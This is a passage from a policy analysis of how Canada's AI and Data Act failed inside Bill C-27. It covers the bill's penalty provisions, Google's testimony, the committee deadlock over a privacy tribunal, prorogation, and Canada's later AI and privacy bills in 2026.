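| AIDA, regulatory offence (section 30) | Breaking the duties in sections 6 to 12; obstructing or misleading officials or auditors | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
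| AIDA, general offences (sections 38 to 40) | Using personal information known or believed to be unlawfully obtained; knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that does serious harm; fraud | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
| EU deal, December 2023 | Breaches of the AI Act, by type | From €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover to €35 million or 7% |

A better version of the objection is that AIDA used criminal law. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a regulator imposes administrative penalties to encourage compliance, whereas the fines in sections 30 and 40 would have followed a criminal proceeding before a court. Under section 40, an individual could also have gone to prison for up to five years less a day. The EU's fines are administrative. Craig had made this point just before Patell spoke, and said she knew of no OECD partner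 that took "that approach". Patell used the same words, so she may well have meant the criminal provisions too, in which case her answer was much more accurate.

An honest mistake would not have led to the 5% fine. Releasing a harmful system would have been an offence only if the person knew it was likely to cause serious harm, or was reckless about that risk, and the harm then occurred. The fraud offence would have required an intent to defraud the public and a substantial loss.

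Section 30 was a more realistic worry for an ordinary company. It made any breach of sections 6 to 12 an offence, and the minister's amendments filled those sections with new duties, including all those for general-purpose systems. A company that failed to write a proper manual could in theory have faced prosecution. It could defend itself by showing due diligence, and the government could have used an administrative penalty instead, but the text didn't reserve prosecution for serious cases. Foster's warning that criminal provisions would have a chilling effect if the duties were unclear applies better here than to the 5% fine.

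Patell's remark about "a likelihood to contravene" was misplaced. The phrase comes from proposed section 15, under which the Commissioner could audit a company on reasonable grounds to believe that it "has contravened or is likely to contravene" its duties. Sections 38 to 40 don't contain it. In section 39, "likely" describes the harm a system might cause, and a company could not have been fined merely because it seemed likely to break the law.

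She did have a point about audits. According to the Library of Parliament, section 15 of the June 2022 bill required grounds to believe that a company had already broken the rules. The amendments widened the audit power to cover breaches that hadn't happened yet, a change that is easy to miss because the merged text runs old and new words together. There is a case for the wider power, since the law was meant to prevent harm, but an audit that the company might have had to pay for was a lot to base on a prediction.

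### Trust and motive

Masse said the committee could either trust a somewhat vague bill and the regulations to follow, or trust the industry by passing nothing. He then cited a $5 billion American penalty against Facebook over privacy, a European fine of almost $900 million for Amazon, and a $20 million settlement by Microsoft over children's privacy. Each time he asked whether Canadians had suffered the same violation and received anything for it, but none of the three witnesses could tell him.

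Masse raised a $700 million antitrust case against Google and a lawsuit over Chrome's incognito mode, in which users said the company had tracked them while they thought they were browsing privately. He called the second a $5 billion fine, but that was the amount the plaintiffs had sought, and DeVries explained that the case was private litigation that had ended in a settlement. DeVries wasn't aware of the settlement applying outside the United States, but Google had made its changes to incognito mode worldwide. He said they made the feature clearer without changing how it worked.

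Masse concluded that Canadians use the same products but don't get the same compensation. This is awkward for companies that ask for harmonized rules, because none of them offered harmonized remedies. It does less to support AIDA, which gave individuals no right to sue and no share of the fines. His examples still show that these companies had broken rules, or faced serious claims that they had, in places where someone could enforce them, which is a reason not to rely on voluntary codes.

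He made a similar argument about Canada's planned 3% tax on digital services. All four companies said they preferred an international approach, and Patell said Google supported the OECD's process. Masse replied that the process could take another decade, and that members of the US Congress whom the companies had lobbied were pressing Canada to drop the tax. As with AI, Google supported the goal and wanted to reach it with other countries, a position that can be sincere and still delay action for a long time.

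Garon suspected the witnesses' motives because they had mentioned so many other laws. During the hearing he had noted seven possible changes to laws including the Criminal Code, the Canada Elections Act and the Copyright Act, and he thought they would take endless legislative work. He asked each company to send the committee a written list of every statute it would change. Foster called that "a significant undertaking" and said some laws might already cover AI without amendment.

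When the Conservative MP Ryan Williams asked about sexual deepfakes, Foster and Curran said changing the Criminal Code would be quicker than AIDA, and Patell agreed that other laws were a better way to address the problem. The companies' approach seems right here, because the harm is specific and a criminal law against sharing intimate images already existed. Discrimination by hiring or lending software is harder to deal with one statute at a time, because someone has to look for it before anyone knows to complain.

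The charge of not wanting any regulation fits Google less well than Amazon. Patell told Turnbull that some adjustments to the bill could "land it in a really workable place", and she asked Parliament to use other statutes instead only for deepfakes. But waiting for international partners and giving sector regulators more work would both have taken time, and she never said how long Google thought Canada should go without a law.

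## How the bill died and what Canada did next

After Google's appearance, the industry committee held only two more meetings with witnesses, on 12 and 14 February 2024. It started voting on the bill in April but did not get past the privacy half. It therefore never voted on AIDA or the minister's amendments to it, which much of the companies' testimony was about.

### Clause-by-clause

Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), a tally by the law firm Gowling WLG, counted 69 witnesses: 20 from industry, 18 scholars, 17 lawyers and 14 government officials. Harms from AI came up at 65% of the meetings. The privacy tribunal proposed in Part 2 of the bill came up at 60%, and that proposal stopped the bill.

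The committee began clause-by-clause review on 8 April. It took the clauses in order, so it had to finish clause 2, which contained the entire Consumer Privacy Protection Act, before reaching AIDA in clause 39. The first amendment passed by six votes to five. Lightbound, the chair, congratulated members on "the first of 156 amendments on clause 2", according to openparliament.ca.

By the end of May, the committee had spent ten meetings on this stage and considered 11 amendments, eight of them Conservative. At that rate, clause 2 alone would have needed about 130 more meetings. The committee might have sped up after resolving its main disputes, but it never resolved the one over the tribunal.

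Under the bill, the tribunal would have heard appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and imposed the fines. A Conservative amendment would have let the Commissioner impose the fines and let companies challenge the decisions in court. Perkins called the tribunal an added layer of bureaucracy. Masse, of the New Democrats, thought political appointees would overrule an independent watchdog. The Liberals had a minority in the House and five of the 11 votes on the committee, so they could not keep the tribunal without another party's support.

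Other business also took up the committee's time. On 27 May, with the tribunal amendment still under debate, Perkins moved to summon witnesses about alleged conflicts of interest at Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federal fund for clean technology. The Liberals tried to end that debate and lost six to five, according to the minutes of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. After one more meeting on 29 May, the committee did not return to the bill until September.

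The same amendment was still pending on 19 September, when Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative, proposed a study of a loan program for young entrepreneurs. Garon, of the Bloc Québécois, objected that the motion would clog the agenda for weeks, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #134 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He wanted to split the bill and pass the parts separately.

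Four days later the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology agreed to set the bill aside to study credit card practices. It would return to the bill on 21 October and take up no other study until it had finished its clause-by-clause review. According to the committee's records, Perkins had the words "unless otherwise determined by the committee" added to the motion.

The last meeting on the bill was on 26 September. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 136* (2024), members first dealt with another motion about SDTC, then spent a few minutes on the tribunal amendment. Masse suggested waiting for the government to come back with a new position. Perkins then moved a motion on subsidies for electric vehicle batteries. Lightbound thanked him for the "short intermission on Bill C-27" and soon let the department's officials go home.

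The new position never came. By 21 November, a month after the committee was supposed to have resumed, Masse was asking "where the hell are the amendments". The House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #146 for Industry, Science and Technology* records Perkins saying that all three opposition parties had told Champagne what they needed, and that Champagne had promised changes to both the tribunal and the AI part. The committee postponed the bill until at least February 2025.

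Champagne appeared before the committee on 9 December and said he was willing to look at the tribunal. Asked when he would have a proposal, he said very soon but gave no date (House of Commons, *Evidence of meeting #151 for Industry, Science and Technology*). The next day, Masse asked the House to let the committee divide the bill so that the privacy parts could go ahead without AIDA. The debate ran out of time that afternoon without a vote (House of Commons, 2024).

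On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued. Bill C-27 was still in committee, and Parliament's official record lists every later stage as "not reached".

### Who or what was to blame

The tribunal was the immediate obstacle, but removing it might not have saved AIDA. Perkins said the opposition also required changes to the AI part of the bill, so a deal on the tribunal could have moved the argument to clause 39. A deal would have done more for the privacy part, where the parties were closer to agreement.

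Both main parties contributed to the delay. The Conservatives repeatedly raised other business at meetings on the bill, and the government did not produce its promised compromise that autumn. Masse accused the Liberals of filibustering their own bill at the last two meetings before a break. Kevin Lamoureux, who spoke for the government in the December debate, replied that opposition members had filibustered too. The minutes and transcripts contain evidence that each side could cite.

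Lamoureux also blamed the Conservatives for blocking business in the House itself, by his count for seven or eight weeks. But AIDA was still in committee, and committees kept meeting throughout. The industry committee spent time that autumn on credit cards and government spending. The blockade would have mattered to AIDA if the committee had finished the bill and sent it back to the House.

A more basic mistake was putting AIDA in the same bill as the privacy reforms. Masse said he had asked Champagne to separate them in 2022. Lamoureux answered that a split could prevent one of the two from passing. He was probably right, and AIDA would have been the one left behind, since Masse wanted to rescue the privacy parts first. Keeping the bill whole prevented that, but neither half passed.

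### Critics and supporters of AIDA

AIDA had few committed defenders outside the government. The best known was Yoshua Bengio, who, two days before Google's appearance, had urged the committee to pass a law quickly, even an imperfect one. Masse recalled that other witnesses, most of them speaking for business, disliked the bill but preferred any law to none.

A joint letter of 24 April 2024 asked the government to send AIDA back for public consultation and redrafting. Masse read the names of 23 organizations into the record and said 34 individuals had also signed. The organizations included Amnesty International's Canadian section, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and a large public-sector union, but also the right-leaning Macdonald-Laurier Institute and a marketing association. Masse took this as a general consensus that the legislation was a disaster. He overstated the agreement,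 given Bengio's position, but the list was broader than the usual coalition of privacy groups.

Masse had quoted a *Hill Times* article by Andrew Clement, who thought the government had written AIDA too hastily and should start again, using the EU's AI Act as one of its models. Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company that made BlackBerry phones, was another witness critical of the bill, and the Centre for Digital Rights, which he founded, signed the joint letter. These critics mostly wanted a stronger law with more independent oversight, while Google and the other companies wanted a narrower one. Champagne could hardly have satisfied both groups by amending the bill, and a concession to one would have confirmed the other's suspicions.

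The bill's timing added to its problems. Bloc MP Sébastien Lemire said it was outdated almost as soon as it appeared, because ChatGPT came out a few months later. The minister's amendments addressed this with rules for general-purpose systems. Masse told the House in December 2024 that the amendments were only ideas and not in legal form. That was true when Champagne first described them in September 2023, but they were in legal form by that November.

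### The missing consultation

Most of the critics shared one complaint with the four companies, which had told Perkins they knew of no consultation before the government tabled the bill. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later gave the same account. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*, she said AIDA "just appeared on the scene" in June 2022 and surprised companies, academics and civil society. She said there was no public consultation, though there might have been private discussions.

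Champagne defended himself by saying the government had held some 300 meetings about the bill. Those meetings took place after he had tabled it, so they could improve the text but couldn't influence the decision to write this kind of law. Scassa thought early consultation would also have helped the government explain its approach, which it did only in the companion paper, nine months after tabling the bill. By then, in her view, misconceptions about the bill had made it hard to move forward.

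The large technology companies' answers suggest that they influenced AIDA when the government was deciding how to amend it, rather than when it was first designed. Masse told the House that Champagne listened to lobbyists and chief executives, and he may have been right about the privacy half of the bill, which had a predecessor in 2020.

### What the lobbying records show

Black, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy*, use AIDA as one of four case studies. They write that large technology companies lobbied for a process that favoured industry and for voluntary, flexible rules. They attribute the bill's failure partly to politics and public opposition, and partly to that process, which they say lost the bill the trust of privacy advocates and other groups.

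The argument about trust is plausible, and the joint letter supports it. The evidence about the companies is thinner. Canada's lobbying registry can show that a company contacted a department or an MP, and under which subject heading, but Black and colleagues complain that many records contain little or nothing about what the company asked for. Canada doesn't make companies disclose how much they spend on lobbying, and the registry doesn't cover influence through trade associations or sponsored research very well. A long list of meetings therefore can't show that Google opposed a particular clause, much less that its opposition changed a minister's mind.

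Black and colleagues also describe AIDA as a "win-win" for the companies, which would end up with either outdated law or a new law too weak to protect the public. This may be true, but the theory is hard to test because both the bill's passage and its failure would count as successes for industry. One of the bill's prominent critics founded the paper's publisher, the Balsillie School of International Affairs, which is a possible source of bias but doesn't make the analysis wrong.

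The committee's record offers little evidence that industry killed the bill. The amendment that blocked it was about who should fine companies for privacy violations, and the opposition parties wanted to give the Privacy Commissioner more power. Industry was not united behind delay, either. According to Masse, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce supported splitting the bill so that the privacy part could advance. Company objections probably contributed by making AIDA look less finished and giving MPs more reasons to hesitate.

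### Canadian policy after AIDA

The government launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI, and the institute continued after the bill died. It is a research body, so it could not take over the enforcement powers that AIDA would have given the AI and Data Commissioner.

After the Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister for AI. He said early on that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits, and he described the rules he wanted as "light, tight, right". This was a clear change from Champagne, who had argued for a law.

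Scassa told the committee in early 2026 that the signals against reviving AIDA now seemed clear. But she said Canada still had rules on AI, contrary to what 92% of Canadians believed, according to a KPMG survey she cited. Privacy law already applied to many AI systems. Privacy commissioners, the Competition Bureau, human rights commissions and financial regulators had issued policies or guidance. Federal departments had followed a directive on automated decisions since 2019, and the government was testing a public register of its own AI systems.

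She criticized these rules as scattered and often voluntary. Large companies can afford lawyers to track them, but a small business may not know they exist. She proposed a national body to coordinate the rules and take complaints, and a plan showing which laws needed to change. The existing regulators might also need more money and new powers. A sector-by-sector approach had the same weaknesses in 2024, when Patell recommended giving those regulators a larger role.

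In June 2026 the government released a national AI strategy and introduced several digital measures within about two weeks (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The measures included a requirement that social media platforms ban children under 16. In an interview with Nichols (2026, *Q&A*) the following month, Solomon called AI a foundational technology, encouraged Canadians to adopt it and said the country needed digital alternatives under its own control.

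Two bills from that month matter most for companies like Google. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it a good first step but said much would depend on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted it to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

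Bill C-36, which Solomon's ministry introduced on 15 June, revives the privacy reforms. It would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). It contains no successor to AIDA, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes. The government has thus separated privacy from AI, as Masse asked in 2022. In July 2026 the bill was still awaiting second-reading debate, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026).

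The government also plans a new regulator for both online safety and privacy. Experts are divided on it, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026).

### How much of this Google asked for

Current policy resembles several of Google's 2024 requests. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, and Scassa said the government was exploring how standards and certification could help Canadian businesses meet the EU's requirements, which is close to what Patell meant by interoperability. A bill aimed at chatbots also fits her preference for rules about specific applications better than AIDA's general-purpose category did, although it could well subject Gemini to new requirements.

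The resemblance is limited because Canada kept the sector regulators but never passed the law that Patell wanted them to apply. The regulators therefore have no common definition of a high-impact system and no general duty to enforce, and there is currently no statute to which her harm threshold and list of factors could be added.

Google also got part of what it wanted on the digital services tax. Carney withdrew the tax under pressure from the United States, and Canada received nothing in return, according to Black and colleagues. This was not the international approach the companies had said they preferred.

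None of this shows that Google's testimony changed the policy. A new prime minister, American trade pressure and a greater interest in economic growth would explain most of the change without Patell's testimony. Google's later lobbying on digital rules is also hard to interpret. The company registered contacts about online content during the debate on the Online Harms Act, which the government tabled later in February 2024 and which also died with the session. Black and colleagues read these entries as an attempt to limit rules on content moderation and recommendation systems, which Patell had left out of her testimony on AIDA. But the entries list subjects rather than positions, so this is an inference. The paper also reports that most of Google's in-house lobbyists in Canada used to work for the government, which is some evidence of the company's access but very little evidence of what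 it asked for.
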